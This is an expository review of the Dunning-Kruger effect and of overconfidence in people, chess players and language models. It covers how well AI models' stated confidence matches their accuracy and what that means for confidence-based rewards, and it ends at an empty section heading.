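Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, asked people to rate their own abilities. They proposed that people who lack a skill often also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. For example, a writer who does not know a grammar rule will break it and not see the error. This idea became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

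Kruger and Dunning's first experiment tested humour. Sixty-five Cornell University students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. On average, the students put their ability to recognise what is funny at the 66th percentile. The lowest-scoring quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 58th.

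The next three experiments used questions with definite right answers. One used 20 logic questions from a guide to the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), another used 20 grammar questions, and the last used 10 puzzles about which cards to turn over to check a rule.

| Test and quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, lowest | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
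| Logic, highest | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar, lowest | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar, highest | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles, lowest | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Card puzzles, highest | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

On the logic test, the 45 students estimated an average score of 13.3 and actually scored 12.9, so as a group they barely overestimated their scores. Yet they placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, which means most of the group's overconfidence was overplacement, or rating themselves too highly relative to others.

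Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters to mark five classmates' papers. The highest quarter's marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the lowest quarter. After marking, the highest quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low. The lowest quarter did not lower theirs, even though they had just seen better work.

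In the card-puzzle experiment, half of the 140 students then received about ten minutes of training in how to solve such puzzles, and all of them reviewed their own answers afterwards. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, the trained students lowered their average estimate of how many they had answered correctly from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students in this quarter also correctly marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 in the untrained group.

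Kruger and Dunning assigned the training at random, so their result is good evidence that learning the right method helps people recognise their earlier mistakes. All ten puzzles had a similar structure, so a single misunderstanding could make every answer wrong. However, the students learned the method from the training packet, so the result does not show that they could have found their mistakes on their own.

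### How much of the pattern is statistical?

Critics object that regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging themselves. Because self-ratings and test scores are imperfectly correlated, people with the lowest or highest scores will tend to have self-ratings that are closer to the average.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and replied that regression alone would make the errors at both ends about equal. But most people also tend to rate themselves above average, which increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. Suppose that everyone's self-rating is only a quarter as far from the average as their actual percentile, which is roughly what the correlation and spread of ratings in the humour experiment imply. Suppose also that every rating is then raised by 16 points, so that the average is 66, as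 in that experiment.

| Actual percentile | Error from regression alone | Error after adding 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 points too high | 44.5 points too high |
| 88 | 28.5 points too low | 12.5 points too low |

People at the 12th percentile would then put themselves at about the 57th, close to the 58th that Kruger and Dunning reported. The calculation applies the same rule to everyone, so the result does not depend on low scorers being worse at judging themselves.

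The pooled results in *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* fit a similar pattern. People in the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their rank by 37 percentile points, and those in the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by 20. If the relationship between estimated and actual rank is a straight line, regression toward the mean accounts for about 29 points of error at each end, and a general upward shift adds about 9 points to everyone's estimate.

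Using percentiles also makes the error look larger, according to an article in Scientific American. The lowest-scoring quarter of people on the logic test overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points, but they overestimated their score by fewer than five questions out of 20.

Regression to the mean is strong here because people's self-ratings correlate only weakly with their test scores, so it does not show that the ratings are accurate. The dispute is about whether low performers are worse than others at telling when they are right.

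This is hard to settle because people who make more mistakes have more chances to overlook one. Suppose two students take a 20-question test. Both feel sure of 90% of their right answers and 50% of their wrong ones, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart. If the first student gets five questions right, she feels sure of 12 answers on average (4.5 right and 7.5 wrong) and overestimates her score by seven. If the second gets 15 right, she feels sure of 16 on average and overestimates by only one.

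The same problem affects the marking scores in Kruger and Dunning's card-puzzle experiment. A student who ticks every answer as correct will mark exactly as accurately as they answered, without distinguishing any right answer from any wrong one.

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020), Gignac and Zajenkowski reasoned that if people with less ability judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should be more scattered around the overall trend. In data on intelligence, they found that the scatter was about equally large at every level. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), Avram Hiller replied that this result probably came from the way they had recoded participants' self-ratings. If so, it is not good evidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect is merely a statistical artefact.

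*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic tests with about 4,000 people each. It modelled self-assessment as combining a person's prior belief about their ability with their impression of whether each answer was right. In this model, people with unclear impressions stay close to their prior belief, so those who expect to do fairly well overestimate a poor score. The data supported a version of the model in which low performers are less able to tell whether their answers are right.

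Some evidence supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation for grammar and logic, but their graphs exaggerate the effect. Low scorers usually overestimate themselves, mostly for reasons that need not involve any special lack of insight. Kruger and Dunning's experiments don't support the popular claim that the least skilled people are the most confident. The lowest-scoring quarter usually rated themselves lower than the highest-scoring quarter did, and the two groups' estimates of their own scores on the logic test were almost the same.

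### Chess players who know their ratings

Students may overestimate themselves because they rarely learn how they compare with others. Tournament chess players constantly get this information from their public Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected against rated opponents and fall when the player does worse. On the German scale described in *Playing off the curve*, beginners usually start at around 800, average players have about 1,500, and grandmasters have more than 2,500.

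Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries in a preregistered study and a replication. The players were 5 to 88 years old and averaged 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 Elo points above their ratings. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while top players' self-assessments matched their ratings.

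The Elo formula converts a rating difference into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If a player is D points stronger than her opponent, her expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 89, the expected score is about 0.63 per game. If a player is right that she is 89 points stronger than her official rating, she should score about 6.3 points in ten games against an opponent with the same official rating, and the opponent about 3.7. Heck and colleagues describe this ratio as nearly 2 to 1, although it is closer to 5 to 3.

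According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, average-rated players expected to win about six games in a hypothetical ten-game match against an equally rated opponent. About 60% of all the players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

Real improvement could explain some of this overconfidence. Ratings depend on past games, so a child who has improved quickly may have a rating that is much too low. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the players' ratings a year later, and only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed.

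This is a strict test, because ratings change slowly. In a common version of the system, a player's rating changes after each game by 20 times the difference between her actual and expected scores. A player who was 89 points underrated would at first gain only about 2.5 points per game, on average, against equally rated opponents. After 30 such games, she would on average have gained a little over half of the 89 points. Some players who did not reach their claimed level may therefore have been partly right.

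However, unrated improvement is unlikely to explain the whole result. It should be most common among young and new players, but Heck and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in every sociodemographic group they examined. It also doesn't easily explain the match predictions. If all players were underrated by the same amount, two players with equal ratings would still be evenly matched, so they couldn't both be right to expect 63% of the points. For the predictions to be accurate, the players who took part would have to be much more underrated than their typical opponents.

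Players may instead know how good they are but be too optimistic about their future results. *Unskilled and optimistic* found this among bridge players, who had a good idea of their skill relative to others but still predicted better results than they achieved. Optimism fits the chess players' match predictions, but it less easily explains why they also put their *current* ability above their rating. Some may have been thinking of how they play on a good day.

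The chess players were overconfident, but their self-ratings were probably much more strongly correlated with performance than most people's. They knew their official ratings, and an error of 89 points is small on a scale where about 1,700 points separate beginners from grandmasters. A reliable external check can therefore give people a good idea of their rank without entirely removing their tendency to overrate themselves.

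### Solving LSAT problems with a chatbot

A person working with a chatbot has to judge both her own reasoning and the chatbot's. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied this with 20 LSAT logic problems in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. In the first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, compared with 9.45 for people who took the same test without help in the experiments by Jansen and her colleagues. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65.

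The second study included 245 people with the chatbot and its own comparison group of 207 people without it. Fernandes and colleagues told both groups they could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without ChatGPT | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

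In the second study, using ChatGPT raised participants' scores by 3.6 and their estimates of those scores by 3.5, so they overestimated by about the same amount. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes the gap between performance and self-assessment as widening with AI help, which this direct comparison does not support. Participants' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones also hardly differed. The average AUROC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, only modestly better than chance.

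The overestimates with ChatGPT may partly reflect too much trust in the chatbot. After the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the problems, about four more than it did. About 59% also described pasting in the questions and accepting the answers with little checking.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared among ChatGPT users. Their model had one parameter for general overestimation and another for how weakly people's estimates tracked their skill, and the second was close to the value for no distortion. But ChatGPT had brought most scores close to its own, so there were few differences in skill for the estimates to track. The lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated their scores by more than the highest-scoring quarter did. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may have made people about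 equally skilled without making them more aware of their mistakes.

People sometimes underestimate their test scores. In an experiment with 704 people reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who had worked without AI predicted final-test scores that were on average 0.93 questions out of six too low. In the four groups that had used AI, the average predictions were too low by 0.53 to 0.68 questions. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This may be another case of the tendency Moore and Healy described for people to underestimate their scores on easy tasks, but whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves on one test does not reliably predict which they will do on another.

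### Self-ratings and learning

A correlation between self-ratings and scores does not show that self-assessment helps anyone learn. Students who rate themselves highly may do well because they remember earlier successes, because confidence leads them to work harder, or because good teaching improved both their skill and their ability to judge it. Correlations are higher for familiar tasks, which may be because experience improves self-assessment or because people who judge themselves inaccurately are more likely to give up a task before it becomes familiar.

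Most of these correlations also compare different people, whereas a student working alone has to compare her own answers. Suppose every student in a class feels surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, but some give high confidence ratings overall and others give low ones. The correlation between average confidence and test scores could then be zero, even though each student could use her confidence to choose which problems to try again. Conversely, students may know roughly who is best at algebra without knowing which of their own solutions are wrong.

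The chess study followed players over time and showed that they remained overconfident after years of feedback. All of them had public ratings, so the study doesn't show how overconfident they would have been without feedback.

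## Language models' stated confidence compared with their accuracy

A language model can attach a confidence to each of thousands of answers, so researchers can measure its calibration and its discrimination separately.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced or tested several methods that researchers still use to measure a model's confidence. In the simplest, researchers give the model a question with lettered options and look up the probability it gives to each letter as the next token. If "(B)" has a probability of 0.85, the model's confidence in B is 85%. If the model answered in its own words instead, it might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", and neither figure alone would measure its confidence in the answer.

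The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format, even on difficult tests. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence in open-ended answers by showing it a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true or false, and reading the probability it assigns to "true", called P(True). When Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, calibration became reasonable. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

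A model can also write out its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "very high". This works even if the developer does not reveal token probabilities. But the model generates this statement like any other text, so it may only be imitating how people express confidence.

The confidence a model states can depend on how it is asked. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got 91% right, and the confidence it stated with its answers was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03. When they asked it separately for the probability that the same answers were true, the probabilities it gave averaged 78%. Rewording that second question moved the stated probability across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of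 the two models' answers.

Errors in the answer key can also distort the results, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. Automatic scoring rejected four of DeepSeek Flash's right answers and three of Claude Sonnet 5's, for reasons such as "Hazell" not matching "James Hazell".

### How well confidence ranks answers

In the same trivia test, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement between the original answer and three further answers had lower AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many answers tied. The models also sometimes repeated their mistakes, with all three further answers matching the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These AUROCs are imprecise because each model made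 so few errors.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing four models on six benchmarks of reasoning, code and image questions. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. Agreement among ten samples ranked answers better than stated confidence did in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. It did better on all six benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Flash but worse on all six for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the better signal depends on the model.

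To check whether confidence only reflected how hard questions are for models in general, Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers only between questions that the other three models had solved equally often. Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.74 across all their benchmarks, including agent tasks. Three other models' success is a coarse measure of difficulty, but the result suggests that stated confidence also carries information about the particular model's performance.

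### Do weaker models overestimate themselves more?

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models 6,000 questions each and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The least accurate model was by far the most overconfident, which they described as a Dunning-Kruger pattern. The last column below shows what each model's expected calibration error (ECE) would have been if it had always stated 95% confidence.

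| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE at a constant 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 | 0.24 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 | 0.72 |

Less accurate models were generally more overconfident, but most of this pattern would appear even if every model stated the same confidence. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a plot of overconfidence against accuracy has accuracy on both axes. Models with the same stated confidence would fall on a straight downward line, even if none could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The main exception to the pattern is Claude Haiku 4.5, which was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but better calibrated.

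The pattern therefore depends heavily on Kimi K2, whose scores look unreliable. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%. The low score more likely reflects a fault in reading or scoring its answers than a lack of knowledge.

Some of the confidence data also look wrong. Ghosh and Panday report a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 86 cannot have a standard deviation above about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure of 16.1 is also impossible, since the limit for its mean is about 7. Either some recorded scores fell outside the scale or the calculation was wrong. This matters because they treat Claude Haiku 4.5's large spread as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question.

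As in the dispute over Kruger and Dunning's results, the test is whether weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Ghosh and Panday's data don't show that they are. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.18 for all four models, and it was lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model (0.01), than for Kimi K2 (0.10).

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports that overconfidence was greater in weaker models and in languages where models did poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog. This pattern would also appear if models were about equally confident regardless of their accuracy.

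The study also measured relative confidence by repeatedly asking a model which of two questions it was more confident of answering. It converted these choices into ratings, similar to Elo ratings in chess, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. These ratings rank questions by the model's confidence but don't show how many it expects to get right. Even a model that could answer every question, or none, would have a highest-rated and a lowest-rated question. Subtracting accuracy from these ratings therefore doesn't measure overconfidence.

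The study's main correlation, 0.775, also doesn't support the label, because it shows that the gap between absolute and relative confidence was larger where accuracy was higher. The study reports the same correlation and the same p-value, about 0.00000002, for the 37 languages and for the six models. Six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, too few for a rank correlation to reach that p-value. The study leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical.

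In wider comparisons, less accurate models are not consistently worse calibrated. On all six of Zhang and colleagues' reasoning, code and image benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had a higher ECE. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Gemini had an accuracy of 71% and an ECE of 0.22, while Claude had an accuracy of 67% and an ECE of 0.06. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Most of this evidence fits a simpler pattern in which many models state high confidence almost regardless of the task, so they are most overconfident where they do worst.

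### Instruction tuning and ownership

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then use instruction tuning to make it follow requests, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability across options. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. Answers keep the same order of confidence, so in this case the adjustment changes calibration but not AUROC.

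In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. They tested the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template, and 0.22 with it. Tuning made the models more overconfident even though it also raised their accuracy by 3.7 points.

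Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested for an "ownership bias" by asking the model to rate its confidence in an answer that appeared either in the assistant's turn, after the user's question, or in the user's own message. They tried every option of each multiple-choice question in both positions, so the two conditions had the same questions and answers, and the same share of correct answers. Harder questions or worse answers therefore can't explain a difference in confidence between the conditions.

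Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The table gives the increase in percentage points for three ways of measuring confidence.

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options, six models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (maths problems), six models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
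| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), six models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 26% higher confidence, which corresponds to the six-model average for the verbal scale on MMLU. On that scale, the effect was 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model but less than 3 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, should have produced the opposite result, with higher confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models treat an answer in the assistant's turn as one they must have had reason to give. In this experiment that inference would be mistaken, because the researchers inserted the answers, including three wrong ones for every right one on MMLU. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of apparent authorship and does not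 measure how much confidence a model gains from working out an answer. In the percentage and verbal versions, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the effect.

The models were better calibrated when the answer was presented as the user's instead of their own. For P(True) on MMLU, this change lowered the average ECE from 0.29 to 0.19, about halfway back to the base models' 0.10. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged the answers better, because almost anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced the ECE. Only a quarter of the answers were right, so average confidence should have been 25%. Depending on the method, it was between about 50% and 79% for answers shown as the model's own, and between 34% and 61% for answers shown as the user's.

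### Forecasts of success on long tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They used an answer key to label the training data. After training on trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task of completing passages from stories.

Language models that haven't been trained to forecast their own success usually overestimate it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did not rank them better, except among the Claude models.

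In another experiment, models chose whether to accept each of nine contracts in a series, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 had mostly become more cautious, since its forecasts of success fell much less than its acceptance rate and did not become better at separating the tasks it could solve from the rest.

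Working on a task does not reliably improve a model's forecast of whether it will succeed. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of a software repair, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success after finishing than after the first step.

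Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance of success, either before the work or after inspecting the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
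| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the ranking and may have made it worse, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassured the reviewers.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks (11 and 12 points), so the prompt lowered its confidence without making it better at distinguishing successes from failures. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This is consistent with better judgement, but with 100 tasks it could be chance.

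Models' stated confidence can distinguish their successes from their failures much better at the end of a task than in the middle. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. Halfway through, stated confidence averaged 77%, the success rate was 31%, and the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. At the final step, the AUROC reached 0.85, though the models were still badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34.

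Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal partly to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents clearly switched to a different search path at least once in 87% of attempts, so their early confidence often concerned a path they later abandoned. Agents working in a command line switched less often, and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78.

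The agent's final confidence was useful even though it was miscalibrated. Li and colleagues either made the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a task or restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy on all three benchmarks with both models tested.

### What this means for confidence as a reward

Inflated confidence ratings can still work as a reward if better answers get higher ratings, because the training program subtracts each question's average reward. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% for three answers to the same question become +5, 0 and −5 points, and so do ratings of 55%, 50% and 45%. But the ratings must vary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean confidence was 99.9% on three of Ghosh and Panday's four benchmarks, which leaves almost no difference between ratings.

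The ratings must also rank answers to the *same* question, whereas most of the AUROCs above compare answers to different questions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured both for a small agent in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The agent's confidence in the first three steps had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling easy tasks from hard ones, but only 0.61 for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. The second figure is the relevant one for a reward that compares attempts at one task, though it comes from only 20 tasks.

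Hathidara then trained the agent with the reward 1 − (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.30. If the stated confidence is itself the reward, stating 100% always earns the most.

This training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but largely because the agent learned that it usually failed. Its ability to rank attempts at the same task did not measurably improve. In a second simulation, TextWorld, that ability improved early in each attempt, so agents may be able to learn to rank attempts within a task better when training uses real outcomes.

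Ownership bias may also be a problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it was most pronounced for some wrong answers, which received almost no confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. That would reduce the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, whereas an equal increase for all of a model's answers would cancel out when the program compared them. The bias would also favour a model's own answers over answers from another source.

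A model cannot reliably correct its confidence by consulting its own judgments of its past work. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a record of similar past tasks, showing the model's stated confidence and whether it had succeeded. Records with real outcomes greatly improved calibration. Most of the benefit remained when the outcomes came from a separate model that agreed with the answer key 91% of the time. When the model labelled its own outcomes, the record was less useful than one with no outcomes, because the labels were wrong on the confident mistakes that the record was supposed to reveal.

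## Experiments on people who learn without outside feedback

People can get better at a task without finding out which of their answers were right. A well-studied example is perceptual learning, in which people get better with practice at telling similar sights or sounds apart. One explanation is that confidence takes the place of feedback, so that feeling sure of an answer strengthens whatever process led to it and feeling unsure weakens that process.

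### Learning to see faint patterns

*Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea with 29 young women. On each trial, a screen showed a faint striped patch in visual noise for a tenth of a second. The participant rated how sure she was of the patch's tilt, then judged whether it leaned clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference line, and was not told whether she was right.

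Each participant trained with one reference line, either vertical or horizontal, for nine runs of 48 trials in a brain scanner. On half of the trials, a program kept accuracy near 80% by making the patch fainter after right answers and clearer after mistakes. Improvement therefore appeared as a lower threshold, the contrast a person needs to be right about 80% of the time. The average threshold fell from 8.64% contrast in the first run to 7.68% in the last.

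The participants also took tests with both reference lines about a week before training and a day after. Their thresholds improved for the trained line (p < .001) but not for the other (p = .68), and this difference was still detectable ten weeks later (p = .047). Getting used to the equipment or the rating scale should have helped equally with both lines, so it can't explain the difference.

During training, participants were close to chance when they felt least sure, and their accuracy rose steadily with their confidence. This is evidence of discrimination, the ability to tell answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. But the confidence scale ran from none to complete without any percentages, so the experiment did not measure calibration and can't show whether practice made anyone more or less overconfident.

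### Confidence prediction errors

In theories of learning from reward, a prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward she expected. Guggenmos and colleagues replaced reward with confidence. The *confidence prediction error* is

δ = c − c̄

where c is the confidence on the current trial and c̄ is the expected confidence, a running average of earlier ratings. After each trial, the expected confidence moves part of the way towards the latest rating:

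c̄ ← c̄ + α·δ

Suppose a participant expects a confidence of 0.60 but feels 0.80. The error is +0.20, and if α is 0.5, her expected confidence rises to 0.70. If she then feels 0.60 on the next trial, the error is −0.10, because she now expects 0.70.

In the model, detectors for the two tilts send signals to two decision units, one for each answer. After each trial, the connections to the chosen unit change by an amount proportional to δ and to the activity at both ends of the connection. A positive error strengthens the connections that produced the answer, and a negative error weakens them.

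This should help when people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Suppose that a person is right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.65 when right and 0.45 when wrong. Her overall average is 0.61, so the error (her confidence minus that average) averages +0.04 after right answers and −0.16 after wrong ones, and learning favours the right answers. As with confidence rewards for language models, being equally overconfident on every trial would do no lasting harm, because her expected confidence would soon rise to match. But if she felt equally sure of her right and wrong answers, the error would average zero after both.

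The scanner data fit the model. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the confidence prediction error. Participants with a stronger response tended to learn more. The correlation was 0.40 on the left side of the brain (p = .016, one-sided) and a non-significant 0.27 on the right. But 29 people is a small sample for such a correlation, and the researchers did not manipulate confidence. Repeated exposure to the patches may have caused some or all of the improvement, and confidence may only have reflected how clearly each participant saw them.

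### More confidence without better choices

Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, looked for the same mechanism in people learning the values of symbols. The 64 participants completed 11 blocks, each with five new symbols. On each trial, they chose between two symbols, rated their confidence from 0 ("guessing") to 10 ("100% sure"), and saw how many one-euro coins a virtual scratch card contained. In most blocks, the cards stayed covered for 5 to 15 trials after the first 9 to 18, then showed the outcomes again until the end of the block. Participants knew that the covered cards still counted towards their payment.

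Participants chose the better symbol 63% of the time in the first phase and 77% in the last. While the cards were covered, accuracy did not measurably change (p = .726), but confidence rose (p = .002).

This rise was probably too small to make people badly overconfident. If 0 on the scale means a 50% chance of being right and each step adds 5 percentage points, average confidence was about 66% in the first phase and 80% in the last, only three points above accuracy both times. In the last phase, participants were more confident in blocks that had included covered cards than in those that had not, but the difference was only 3% of the scale's length and was significant only on a one-sided test.

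If confidence makes people value their choices more, they should also choose more consistently and rate their preferred symbols more highly. The evidence for both was weaker. Participants tended to become more consistent when the same pair of symbols came up again, but the trend was not significant (p = .064). The share of participants who were perfectly consistent rose from 19% at the second appearance of a pair to 64% at the third, but third appearances were rarer, and perfect consistency is easier over fewer choices. Ratings of the symbols also did not spread apart significantly from before the covered phase to after it (p = .522), although in an exploratory analysis they spread more after longer covered phases.

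Ptasczynski and colleagues compared six models of what happens while outcomes are hidden. In the two confidence models, the value v of the chosen symbol changes by

v ← v + γ·(c − c̄)

where γ determines how strongly confidence affects value.

| Model | Effect of choosing a symbol while outcomes are hidden |
|---|---|
| Static | Its value stays the same |
| Devaluation | Its value shrinks towards zero |
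| Choice | Its value rises by a fixed amount |
| Perseveration | Its value stays the same, but the person tends to repeat the choice when the pair returns |
| Specific confidence | Its value changes with confidence, compared with the average for that symbol |
| General confidence | Its value changes with confidence, compared with the average for all symbols |

The general confidence model fitted people's choices best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. For example, suppose someone values symbol A at €20 and symbol B at €18. She chooses A with a confidence of 0.7 when she expected 0.5. If γ is 8, close to the average in the fitted model, A's value rises to €21.60. With the average amount of randomness in people's choices, her chance of choosing A over B next time rises from 63% to 73%. The same thing happens if B is the better symbol, so she can become more certain of a mistake.

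The best model still wrongly predicted that accuracy would rise slightly, because most of the preferences it strengthened were already correct by the time the cards were covered. In simulations, the increase was at most about one percentage point over ten trials, which the experiment could easily have missed. The perseveration model correctly predicted flat accuracy but not the rise in confidence. Ptasczynski and colleagues conclude that the effects are subtle and acknowledge that they could be false positives.

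They also suggest that stronger preferences may protect people against forgetting. If people's memories of the symbols' values fade while the cards are covered, their accuracy might have fallen if their preferences hadn't grown stronger. The experiment can't test this, because it had no condition in which people made the same choices without confidence affecting the values.

### Whether better insight helps people learn

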